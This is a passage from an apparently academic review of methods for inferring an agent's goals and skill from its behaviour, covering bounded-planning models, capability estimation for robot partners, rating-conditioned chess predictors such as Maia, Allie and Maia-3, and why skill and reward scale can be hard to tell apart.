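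The inferred budgets were easier to interpret than the noise levels. The weakest players appeared to be entirely literal, while stronger ones appeared to mix literal and more strategic descriptions, using the strategic ones only in the hardest rounds. However, the analysis measured skill by the joint success rate of a speaker and listener, so a good speaker with a poor partner could end up in a low-skill group.

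In chess, the budget is the number of positions the player examines. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. A neural network, trained on about 6 million moves from the website Lichess, guided the search by suggesting human-like moves and estimating how good each position was for the player. The rival model varied how closely the search followed the suggested moves.

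Adding search with a fixed budget of 100 positions raised accuracy from 42.06% to 43.64%, about three quarters of the total gain. Fitting budgets to players' ratings added another half a percentage point. The fitted budgets beat the fitted exploration constant by 0.40 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, which suggests that they capture something about skill. They also rose with the time available, which shows that they reflect effort and circumstances as well as ability. Budgets rose with the opponent's rating too, but this is harder to interpret. Online opponents often have similar ratings, so the trend may partly reflect the player's own rating.

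The chess experiment did not infer goal and skill jointly. The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, trained the network that values positions, and then fitted the budgets with that network held fixed. They used ratings only to group players, whereas a rating-conditioned predictor takes the rating as an input. The experiment supports the claim that budgets track skill when the goal is known, but it provides no evidence that the goal could still be inferred correctly if it were unknown and had to be inferred along with the budget.

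### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already used limited search to infer goals while the agent was still moving. Their method does nearly the opposite of the latent inference budget model. It keeps a probability for every goal on a list but assumes in advance how much agents tend to search.

In their model, an agent makes a partial plan, carries it out, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Each time it plans, it randomly draws a limit on the number of states it will examine. It then explores with a noisy version of A* search, a standard algorithm that ranks each state s by f(s), the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The agent examines state s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more random. When the agent reaches its limit, it adopts the plan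 that leads to the last state it selected.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the agent's supposed plan so far. When the agent acts, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and periodically replaces poor hypotheses with copies of better ones. This *particle filter*, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, does not have to solve the whole problem for each goal in advance. In a maze where an agent needs keys to reach one of three gems, it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step. A Boltzmann model took 154 seconds per step, and its calculation of action values still did not converge.

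An example from a follow-up study shows why the source of the error matters. An agent that wants the red gem has to get through two locked doors, and each key works only once. Instead of first collecting the other two keys, it uses the one it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second. People recognised the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, and a model with limited search made the same inference. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. It assumed that an agent seeking the red gem would already know the complete solution, so it treated the wasted key as evidence against that goal.

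In a pilot study with eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that their limited-search method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with average human judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. The comparison was closer on how often each method identified the true goal. One version of the Boltzmann model had advance access to the complete recordings, which helped it concentrate its calculations on relevant states. Halfway through a run in the gem maze, the limited-search method ranked the true goal first 74% of the time and this Boltzmann model 60%. By the three-quarter point, the Boltzmann model led by 80% to 74%. It also led throughout in a simulated computer network with 20 possible attack goals.

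The distribution of search limits is fixed, which is the main gap for an observer who doesn't know the agent's skill. With the settings used, an agent examines 38 states on average before it stops. The observer can infer that a particular plan was short, but can't learn that a particular agent usually stops searching early. The agents for which accuracy fell to 53% examined only about 8 states on average. Treating the average limit as another unknown would address this, but would add many more hypotheses.

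Later work extended the range of mistakes and goals more than it addressed this gap. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, who ran the study with the wasted key, distinguish errors at three levels:

- A mistaken goal is a temporary confusion about the target, such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear".
- A mistaken plan results from not looking far enough ahead.
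- A mistaken action is a slip, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

The length of an error helps to distinguish a slip from a bad plan. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house may have slipped, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan. Across 16 recordings in the gem maze, a model that allowed for both planning errors and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. It did best on recordings with planning errors. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on recordings that contained only slips, but much worse when the plan was at fault. The researchers fitted every model's settings to the human judgements, so the results describe how people interpret mistakes and do not show that the method can measure an individual agent's skill.

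*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the need for a fixed list of goals and combines two skill parameters, the amount of search at each step and a β for the final choice. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a goal as a short computer program, such as one that puts all the utensils in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model proposes programs from one to three demonstrations. A robot planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been if that program were the goal. The score allows separately for a poor choice of strategy and for clumsy movement. The inferred programs raised the robot's success rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with a vision-language model and planner without this scoring.

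A richer set of goals gives an observer more ways to explain a mistake as deliberate, so assumptions about skill matter more. Yet researchers often choose the skill parameters themselves. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses Sequential Inverse Plan Search with β set to 0.5 in advance rather than fitted to behaviour.

### Planning depth that changes with the situation

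People may look far ahead at one moment and hardly at all the next. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer a reward and how far ahead people looked at each moment from their behaviour in two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people drove along a highway and overtook other cars.

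The method learns one reward and four policies that all pursue it. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of future steps, from 2 to 10 in the pedestrian task, and uses a rougher learned estimate for later steps. A separate network sets each policy's weight according to the current situation. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, this raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. Part of the gain came from letting the weights vary within an episode, since a version with constant weights reached 61.7% and 67.5%. A model that imitated people without inferring any reward did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so prediction alone is a poor test of whether a method has found someone's goal.

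Kim and colleagues found that the reward their method learned correlated with the standard method's reward at an average of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Separate runs of their own method agreed with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Adding planning depth improved the predictions considerably but changed the inferred goal little, so the assumption of unlimited foresight may not have distorted the goal very much in these tasks.

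The design limits that conclusion because, as in the chess experiment, the researchers did not let the final skill variable influence the inferred goal. The method learned the reward with the four policies weighted equally, and the researchers fitted the situation-dependent weights only afterwards, with the policies fixed. They found that learning the reward and the weights together predicted individual actions less accurately. Some depth estimates were also unstable. In the driving task, the estimated change in a person's depth near another car was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

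Search depth is only one possible limit on computation. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments that make parameters of limited planning easier to infer.

### Skill as a set of possible actions

An agent may also know the best action and be unable to carry it out. A robot with a damaged joint may have computed an excellent path that its arm can't follow. The natural skill variable in such cases is a *capability*, c, which specifies the actions that the agent can execute in each situation. The surrogate policy becomes

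π(a|s,c) ∝ exp(Q(s,a) / τ) if the agent can execute a, and 0 otherwise

The *temperature* τ is the inverse of β, so a higher temperature makes choices more random. This makes inferior actions more likely, whereas a missing capability removes particular actions, however valuable they would be.

An agent that performs an action once is able to do it, but an agent that never performs it may be unable to or may have had no reason to. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always leaves the bulky objects to a household robot. This could be a sensible division of labour or a sign that the person can't lift them.

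Their method represents a partner's capabilities as a list of yes-or-no entries. It guesses many such lists, simulates how the team would complete the task under each, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, this recovered the partner's list almost perfectly within five tasks. It worked much less well with 15 people playing a cooperative cooking game, in which the researchers disabled some of each player's actions to create three types of partner with known limitations. The method got 46%, 49% and 75% of the entries wrong for the three types, while random guessing would get about half wrong. People had many reasonable ways to prepare the same dish, but the method compared them with a single predicted one. Comparing each person's behaviour with a varied set of plans reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%.

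Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that a partner's capabilities alone are not enough to predict their actions, because capabilities don't determine which of several workable plans the partner prefers. They suggest that future work infer capabilities and preferences together.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* makes a different improvement by using the behaviour of both partners. A helper robot watches two others carry an object. One of them, the constrained robot, has a physical limitation that the helper doesn't know about. The other, the demonstrator, knows about it and compensates. The helper then replaces the demonstrator and has to carry an object past obstacles with the constrained robot, without practising the new task.

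The researchers built three versions of the problem. In the simplest, two agents push the ends of a rod on a flat surface, and the constrained agent can push only within a certain range of directions. The helper considers 2,665 possible ranges. The other two versions use simulated robot arms holding a beam. With fixed bases, the helper considers 172 possible limits on the position or speed of the joints, and with movable bases, it considers 475 combinations of arm and base limits.

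For each candidate capability, the helper predicts how the constrained robot and the demonstrator would act if each chose from its feasible actions by considering the other's likely response. In the rod task, the helper doesn't know how reliably either robot picks good actions. It therefore tries seven temperatures (levels of randomness) for each robot and averages the candidate's likelihood over all 49 pairs. This is joint inference over two kinds of skill, with the reliability of choice averaged out. An observer who assumed one very low temperature could mistake ordinary randomness for a physical limit. Evaluating every candidate this way took too much computation for the robot arms, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the scores.

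The table compares the method with Tisnikar and colleagues' improved version and with a helper that watches only the constrained robot. It gives the average proportion of wrong entries in the description of the limitation, so lower is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Tisnikar and colleagues | Constrained robot only | Both robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 1 | 0.304 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Rod | 8 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
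| Arms, fixed bases | 1 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| Arms, fixed bases | 8 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| Arms, mobile bases | 1 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| Arms, mobile bases | 8 | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

How much the demonstrator's behaviour helped depended on the task. With the rod, watching both robots nearly halved the error after one demonstration, but after eight the constrained robot's own actions were sufficient. With mobile arms, watching both made little difference after one demonstration but reduced the error from 0.042 to 0.009 after eight. With fixed arms, it more than halved the error after one demonstration and after eight. The fixed-arm figures need some care, because the three test cases had one, one and two real restrictions among the description's 18 entries. An observer who always answered "no restrictions" would therefore have an error of 0.074, the same as the earlier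 method. The new method's error of 0.019 corresponds to about one wrong entry across all three cases.

Better estimates led to better teamwork. With eight demonstrations, the helper completed 92.6% of the new rod tasks, 85.2% of those with fixed arms and 63.0% of those with mobile arms. A helper that knew the true limitations completed 96.3%, 88.9% and 70.4%. Each figure is based on 27 trials, so the two helpers differed by only one or two trials on each type of task. A helper with the same planner but no information from the demonstrations succeeded in 51.9%, 0% and 25.9% of trials. Copying the demonstrator's movements failed every time, because the obstacles required movements that the demonstrations didn't contain.

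These are strong results for inferring capability when the goal is known. The helper knew where the robots were trying to take the object, how their actions moved it, and the general rule they used to choose actions. The researchers also generated the demonstrations with that rule, so the assumed model of behaviour was correct, as it was in Jacob and colleagues' mazes. The researchers name relaxing these assumptions as the next step.

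An unknown goal would make the problem much harder. If the constrained robot never pushes to the left, it may be unable to, or it may want the rod to end up on the right. Watching it carry rods to different places helps only if the observer knows it is trying to reach those places. Even then, a robot that cannot push left will behave the same way as one that avoids pushing left whatever the consequences.

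## Chess models that take a player's rating as input

In chess, an observer can use a player's rating as a measure of skill instead of inferring skill from the moves under study. Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, and researchers use these records to train models that predict the moves of players at a given rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, the best-known family of these models.

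These predictors learn from examples which mistakes are common at each level, so they don't need a theory of why people make mistakes, for example that they choose somewhat randomly or look only a few moves ahead.

### Elo ratings

A chess rating measures strength relative to other players. The standard system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970, according to Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan. It predicts the result of a game from the two players' ratings:

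expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected score is 0.5 between equals, 0.76 for a player rated 200 points above the opponent, and 0.91 for one rated 400 points above. After the game, the system corrects each rating by the size of the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, a player rated 1500 gains about 15 points by beating someone rated 1700 and drops about 5 by losing.

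The first formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with players in place of options. It depends only on the difference between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within one pool of players. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and how erratic the player's results are. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the average rating there at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Lichess gives each player a separate rating for each speed of play, including blitz (3 to 8 minutes per player) and rapid (8 to 15 minutes). Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, warn that a player rated 1800 at rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 at blitz.

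A rating can also be out of date. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) give the examples of players who are improving quickly, players who are out of practice, and experienced players who open a second account. The rating calculation also assumes that both players want to win, so someone who loses on purpose drops in rating just as a weak player does.

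### Skill parameters from engine evaluations

Before researchers had networks trained on human games, they measured skill by comparing people's moves with the judgement of a chess engine, a program that plays far better than they do. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, describe strength by the quality of a player's moves instead of the results of their games. The engine gives every legal move i a value vᵢ, and the best move has the value v₀. The model then turns the shortfall of each move into a scaled gap:

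xᵢ = (v₀ − vᵢ) / s

The *sensitivity* parameter s describes how well the player perceives small differences in value, with a lower s meaning better perception. The *consistency* parameter c, an exponent on the gap in value between a move and the best move, describes how rarely the player makes large mistakes. If a move's weight is exp(−xᶜ), where x is the gap divided by s, setting c to 1 gives the Boltzmann model with β = 1/s. Fitting s and c to games by players with known ratings makes it possible to convert a pair of values into an Elo rating.

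The method's inventors recognised that two of its assumptions can conflict. Slides on *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* list them: better moves are more likely at every skill level, and weaker players prefer weaker moves. The problem arises in a position with an attractive mistake, which most beginners may choose over the best move. A Boltzmann model with a positive β always makes the best move the most likely, however low β is, whereas a predictor trained on beginners' games can give the mistake a higher probability.

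### From separate networks to a continuous scale

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg divided Lichess players into nine 100-point rating bands, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. They trained a separate Maia network for each band on 12 million games between players in that band. Each network takes the position and the last six moves by each side and outputs a probability for each possible move. An observer uses a player's rating to choose one of the nine networks, none of which takes the rating as an input.

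Each network was most accurate for players in or just above the rating band it was trained on. The 1900 network predicted 53% of moves by players rated 1900, but only 46% of those by players rated 1100.

Weakened engines did not specialise in this way. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used versions of the engine Stockfish, limited to searches between 1 and 15 moves deep, to predict human moves. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of the moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest searches gave the best predictions even for fairly weak players. Versions of another engine, Leela, taken from early in its training also imitated weak players poorly, since their accuracy was about the same at all ratings. Reducing an engine's search makes it lose more often without reproducing the mistakes of weaker players. An inference budget may therefore be a poor measure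 of skill, although Jacob and colleagues partly avoided this problem by guiding their search with a network trained on human games.

Each of the nine networks has its own accidental errors, so two neighbouring networks may predict different moves because of an irrelevant difference in their training rather than a real difference between players 100 points apart. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and above 2000. For each category it learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the category inside the network.

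The first part of Maia-2 ignores the ratings. It converts the position into a stack of maps, each of which marks some learned feature of the board. The second part combines the maps through *attention*. For each map, the network computes a query and compares it with a key computed from every map, then draws most heavily on the maps whose keys fit the query best. The ratings enter by shifting the queries:

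Q* = Q + (e_own ⊕ e_opponent) W

Here Q is the query computed from the board, the two e's are the embeddings of the player's category and the opponent's, ⊕ joins these embeddings end to end, and W is a table of learned weights. Changing a rating therefore changes which features of the board influence the predicted move. On a fixed set of test positions, changing the player's rating altered up to 22% of Maia-2's predicted moves, and changing the opponent's altered up to 6%.

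Categories allow behaviour to change with rating in any pattern, which was one reason for choosing them. But they also treat a player rated 2050 and one rated 2700 as equals. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, placed ratings on a continuous scale instead. Their model, Allie, learns one embedding for a very weak player and one for a very strong player, and mixes them to represent a rating of k:

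e(k) = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

The weak embedding stands for a rating of 500 and the strong one for 3000. A player rated 1500 has a γ of 0.6, so their embedding is 60% weak and 40% strong. In May 2026, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues released Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. Maia-3 uses the same formula with endpoints of 0 and 5000, so its γ is (5000 − k) / 5000, or 0.7 for the same player.

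Games at every rating train the two endpoint embeddings, so it doesn't matter that few games involve a player rated exactly 1537. Nearby ratings also have similar embeddings, which discourages sudden jumps in the predictions. However, the mixture puts all players on a straight line. Tang and colleagues object in their later work on individual players that a line may be inadequate for aspects of play other than strength. The restriction applies only to the input, and the rest of the network can respond to a point on the line in complicated ways.

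### Accuracy and coherence

Researchers have scored all four models on a test set that Zhang and colleagues assembled from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. It contains 884,049 positions and excludes each player's first five moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which are often hasty.

| Model | How the rating enters | Moves predicted correctly |
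|---|---|---|
| Maia | choice among nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 11 learned categories | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | mixture of two embeddings | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | mixture of two embeddings | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | mixture of two embeddings | 57.1% |

No model could predict close to 100% of human moves, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, and even one person may not choose the same move twice.

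The table doesn't show that mixing embeddings is the best way to represent skill, because the models also differ in other ways. Allie's input is the whole game so far and Maia-3's includes the seven previous positions, while Maia-2's is only the current one. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the seven positions improved accuracy substantially. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 on rapid games, which may have lowered its accuracy on blitz games. GPT-3.5, a general language model, reached 53.7% when prompted with the game's moves, more than either of the first two Maia versions. An experiment within one design isolates the effect of skill better. In a version of Maia-2 trained on less data, removing the attention mechanism that combines ratings with the board reduced average accuracy from 52.7% to 51.8% on a different test set.

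Matching a player's strength is different from matching their moves. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play blitz on Lichess, with its rating input set to the opponent's rating. The experiment included 7,483 games against 2,412 people across all versions of Allie. The version with search looked further ahead in positions where the network predicted a person would think longer. Its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. A 49-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 0.57, so the rating input produced roughly the intended level of play.

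Tang and colleagues also measured whether Maia-2's predictions were consistent across ratings. They counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale. This happened in 27% of the sampled positions for Maia-2, against 1% for the original Maia. They also counted positions in which the predicted move was wrong up to some rating and right at every rating above it. This happened in about 22% of positions for Maia-2 and 17% for the original Maia.

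The first condition is strict, since even a tiny dip between neighbouring ratings fails it. A dip can also reflect how people really play. Intermediate players might fall for a trap because they have learned a rule that beginners don't know, while experts also know the exception. Tang and colleagues therefore chose a design that encourages smooth improvement without forcing it. The 27% shows that Maia-2 is much less erratic than nine separate networks, but not how many of the remaining dips come from the network rather than the players.

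All of these models become less reliable at the top of the rating scale. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that Maia-3's response to the rating input was unreliable above about 2600. His system adjusts Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 most likely moves. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000, but made little difference below 2800. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's preferred move was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. So at this level, Maia-3 is less capable than the players it represents, whatever rating the observer enters.

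Reliable data are also scarce for players rated above 3000. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules made up between 76% and 98% of the records in that range before Carlson removed them. A predictor trained on the raw records would have learned mostly from programs.

### Inferring a rating from moves

An observer who has a player's moves but not their rating can run a rating-conditioned predictor backwards. Bayes' rule gives

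P(rating | moves) ∝ P(rating) × P(move 1 | position 1, rating) × P(move 2 | position 2, rating) × …

The steps are the same as for inferring a goal, with candidate ratings in place of candidate goals. Suppose the player makes four moves and could be rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, with prior probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Move | If rated 1100 | If rated 1500 | If rated 1900 | Posterior for 1100, 1500, 1900 |
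|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptures a piece | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 29%, 50%, 20% |
| Finds a quiet defence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 14%, 47%, 39% |
| Develops a knight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 14%, 47%, 39% |
| Overlooks a threat to a pawn | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 27%, 55%, 19% |

The observer learns almost nothing about the player's rating from the recapture, because it is so obvious, and nothing from the knight move, because players at all levels choose it equally often. The quiet defence nearly doubles the probability that the player is rated 1900, but the oversight lowers it again, so after four moves the observer's estimate is almost back to the prior.

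Real moves are often as uninformative as the recapture. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Estimating a player's rating therefore takes many moves. If each move multiplies the odds of the true rating over a rival by only 1.05 on average, the odds reach about 7 to 1 after 40 moves and 50 to 1 after 80.

The models other than the original Maia also need the opponent's rating, so an observer who doesn't know it has to average over the possible ratings. The model's probabilities must be accurate for all moves, not only the most likely ones, because the formula uses the probability of whichever move the player made. Coherent predictions across ratings are valuable because small accidental differences between neighbouring ratings can add up over a game. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each move is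 separate evidence once the position and the rating are known. If a player misjudges a plan and spends five moves carrying it out, a calculation based on a model that uses only the current position may count one mistake five times. Allie and Maia-3 can partly correct for this because their inputs include earlier moves or positions.

In 2009, before these networks existed, Di Fatta and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for measuring players' strength and argued that it was in principle more accurate than Elo ratings. Omori and Tadepalli trained a network to predict both players' ratings directly from a game's moves and the time on their clocks. They used 1.2 million Lichess games and kept a fifth of them for testing.

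The network's estimates were wrong by 182 rating points on average, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean rating. Without the clock times, the average error rose to 239. The clock times helped most in bullet, a faster form of play than blitz, where they reduced the error from 274 points to 182. How people use their time therefore contains information about skill that the moves alone do not. One game gives only a rough estimate, since an error of 182 points is almost the rating gap at which the stronger player is expected to score 75%.

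The network estimated extreme ratings poorly. In one bullet game, it put players rated 2922 and 3163 at 1459 and 1460, close to the overall average. Very strong players were rare in the training data. A Bayesian observer that used the overall distribution of ratings as its prior would also tend to pull its estimates for unusual players towards the average, but its posterior would show how uncertain those estimates were.

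A rating inferred from moves is especially useful when the player already has one from results. Omori and Tadepalli suggest comparing the two to look for cheaters, such as someone rated 1300 who plays like a 2600 in half of their games. A gap in the other direction is harder to interpret, because a player rated 1900 who plays like an 1100 may be tired, distracted, or not trying to win.

### The missing goal variable

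These models estimate P(move | position, rating) with no variable for the player's goal, so their predictions reflect whatever goals the recorded players had. Those players were usually trying to win, but some will have been content with a draw, trying out an opening, or hoping to finish quickly. The models blend all these goals into one set of probabilities.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the fastest games because players in them often care more about not running out of time than about the quality of their moves. This removed many moves that the model would otherwise have learned as ordinary play for that rating. Players' goals may still vary with the opponent's rating, which is also an input. Tang and colleagues suggest that people may play more cautiously against a stronger opponent and more aggressively against a weaker one. If so, part of this input's effect reflects a change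 in what the player is trying to achieve, although the model represents it as a matter of skill.

Joint inference would need P(move | position, goal, rating), a separate predictor for every goal at every rating. In the earlier example, a player leaves a queen where the opponent can take it. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the player wants to lose, and considers ratings of 1100 and 1900 equally likely. The move probabilities are again invented.

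| Goal and rating | Prior | Chance of leaving the queen | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, rated 1100 | 0.495 | 0.04 | 0.0198 |
| Wants to win, rated 1900 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Wants to lose, rated 1100 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| Wants to lose, rated 1900 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

If the observer doesn't know the rating, this one move raises the probability that the player wants to lose from 1% to about 15%. If the observer knows that the rating is 1100, the probability rises only to 7%, because weak players often overlook such threats. If the rating is 1900, it rises to 50%. A rating earned in earlier games is therefore very useful for inferring a goal. It serves the same purpose as calibrating β on a known reward, and depends on a similar assumption, that the player was trying to win those earlier games.

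Maia or one of its successors could fill in the first two rows of the table, but not the last two. An observer with only those first two rows would conclude that the player was probably rated 1100, and could never conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Training the missing predictors would take a lot of data. The original Maia used 12 million games for each of its nine rating bands, so covering one more goal on the same scale would take another 108 million games by people known to be pursuing that goal. Even if later models needed far fewer games, no website collects large numbers of games by players of every strength who are trying to lose or draw.

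Models built on planning or explicit values can represent a new goal without new data. In Regan and Haworth's approach, the goal enters through the engine's values, so an observer could in principle replace them with values for a different aim and keep s and c. An observer could likewise keep β or an inference budget when the goal changes. But these models have to assume how a lack of skill affects behaviour. Maia and its successors learn this from real players, and what they learn applies to the goals those players had.

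### Differences between players of equal rating

Two people with the same rating who both want to win still play differently. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, measured the difference by fine-tuning a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 players. The table compares these personal models with the original Maia network nearest to each player's rating.

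| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Personal models gained about 4 or 5 percentage points with enough games, but with 1,000 games they did worse than the general model, probably because they overfit the small sample.

The personal models could also identify players. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found the right player 98% of the time by checking whose model best predicted the moves. Random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time. A simpler method that used only the sizes of a player's errors, as judged by an engine, never exceeded 1.4%. Players of similar strength therefore differ much more in which moves they choose than in how large their errors are.

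Few people have played thousands of games, but Tang and colleagues' later model, Maia4All, needs only about 20 from each player. They first trained Maia-2 further on players with long records, giving each of these "prototypes" its own embedding. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes who play most similarly and averages their embeddings. Further training then adjusts this average to fit the new player's games. With 20 games, Maia4All predicted moves with 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Accuracy was 52.5% when training started from the embedding for the player's rating instead, so similar players gave a better starting point than rating alone.

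The further training on prototypes also changed the network, so Maia4All's gain doesn't measure individuality alone. The new embeddings still varied with strength. When Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings in two dimensions, the players fell roughly along a line from weak to strong, with individuals scattered around it.

Carlson's Matilda better separates a player's strength from other differences in how they play. It adds a vector of 32 numbers for each player to Maia-3, which already receives the player's rating and is kept fixed, so the vector has to describe what the rating doesn't. For players rated above 2500, adding the vector reduced prediction error by 0.41%, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual move. For weaker players, whose vectors Carlson fitted separately, the reduction grew from 0.28% at ratings of 2250 to 2500 to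 1.39% at 1000 to 1250. The vectors contained little information about strength. A statistical model predicting players' ratings from them explained only 12% of the variation in the weaker group and 16% in the stronger one.

These gains are smaller than those of the personal Maia models, but the results are not directly comparable. Training a personal model could change the whole network and used many thousands of games. Matilda changed 32 numbers per player and started from a better predictor, whose inputs already included the previous seven positions. Gains were also small for world-class players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 an embedding for each of 16 famous players and raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Comparing how often different kinds of moves occurred still distinguished all 16 players. The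 researchers caution that the players came from different eras, so changes in opening theory may explain part of the difference.

Players with the same rating may still play differently for several reasons. One is *style* in a narrow sense, a habit of choosing one good move over another that is about as good. Another is uneven skill. One player may be strong in endgames and poor at spotting knight attacks, while another with the opposite strengths can have the same rating. Regan and Haworth's model allows for a simple form of this, because different combinations of sensitivity and consistency can correspond to one Elo rating. Players may also have different preferences. For example, one may enjoy risky attacks enough to accept a slightly lower chance of winning.

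Openings account for much of what makes players identifiable. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues ignored the first 30 moves of each game (15 by each player), accuracy at identifying a player from 100 games fell from 98% to 55%. Part of the fall comes from having fewer moves to examine, but players also repeat openings they have studied, which looks more like habit or preparation than general ability. Accuracy of 55% is still far above chance, so players also differ in positions they are unlikely to have seen before.

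Mistakes identified players at least as well as other moves did. Using only moves that reduced a player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the right person 98.9% of the time. Uneven skill is the natural explanation, since players with the same rating seem to misjudge different kinds of positions, but preferences could also contribute. A player who regularly gives up a pawn for a quick attack may misjudge the position every time, or may know the move is weak and enjoy the attack. An engine's evaluation of the move can't distinguish these two cases.

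Carlson found that individual vectors help more at low ratings. He suggests this is because more moves seem reasonable at that level, which would leave more room for style. Beginners may also have larger gaps in their knowledge than experts do, which would produce the same pattern.

The source of these differences doesn't matter for predicting the next move, and a single vector can represent all of them. But an observer who wants to infer goals can't treat the vector as a more detailed measure of skill, because the same 32 numbers would represent both a player's taste for risk and their weakness in endgames.

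## When behaviour cannot tell skill from goal

Unlike Carlson's player vectors, some models have distinct variables for goal and skill, but even they may be unable to separate the two. More data sometimes helps, but in other cases, such as the hard layout of the two-exit maze, no amount of the same kind of data is enough.

### The scale of a goal

In the simplest case, the Boltzmann model, behaviour cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, because β and the action values appear only as a product. Adding the same amount to every action's value also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights exp(βQ) by the same factor.

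Suppose an agent chooses 20 times among three options. It picks the first option ten times and each of the others five times. Under goal A, the options are worth 1, 0 and 0 points. Under goal B, they are worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The observer compares the goals by their *log-likelihood*, the natural logarithm of the probability that each gives to the 20 choices:

β × (10v₁ + 5v₂ + 5v₃) − 20 ln(exp(βv₁) + exp(βv₂) + exp(βv₃))

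Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of the options. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. Log-likelihoods are measured in *nats*, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds between two goals by about 2.7.

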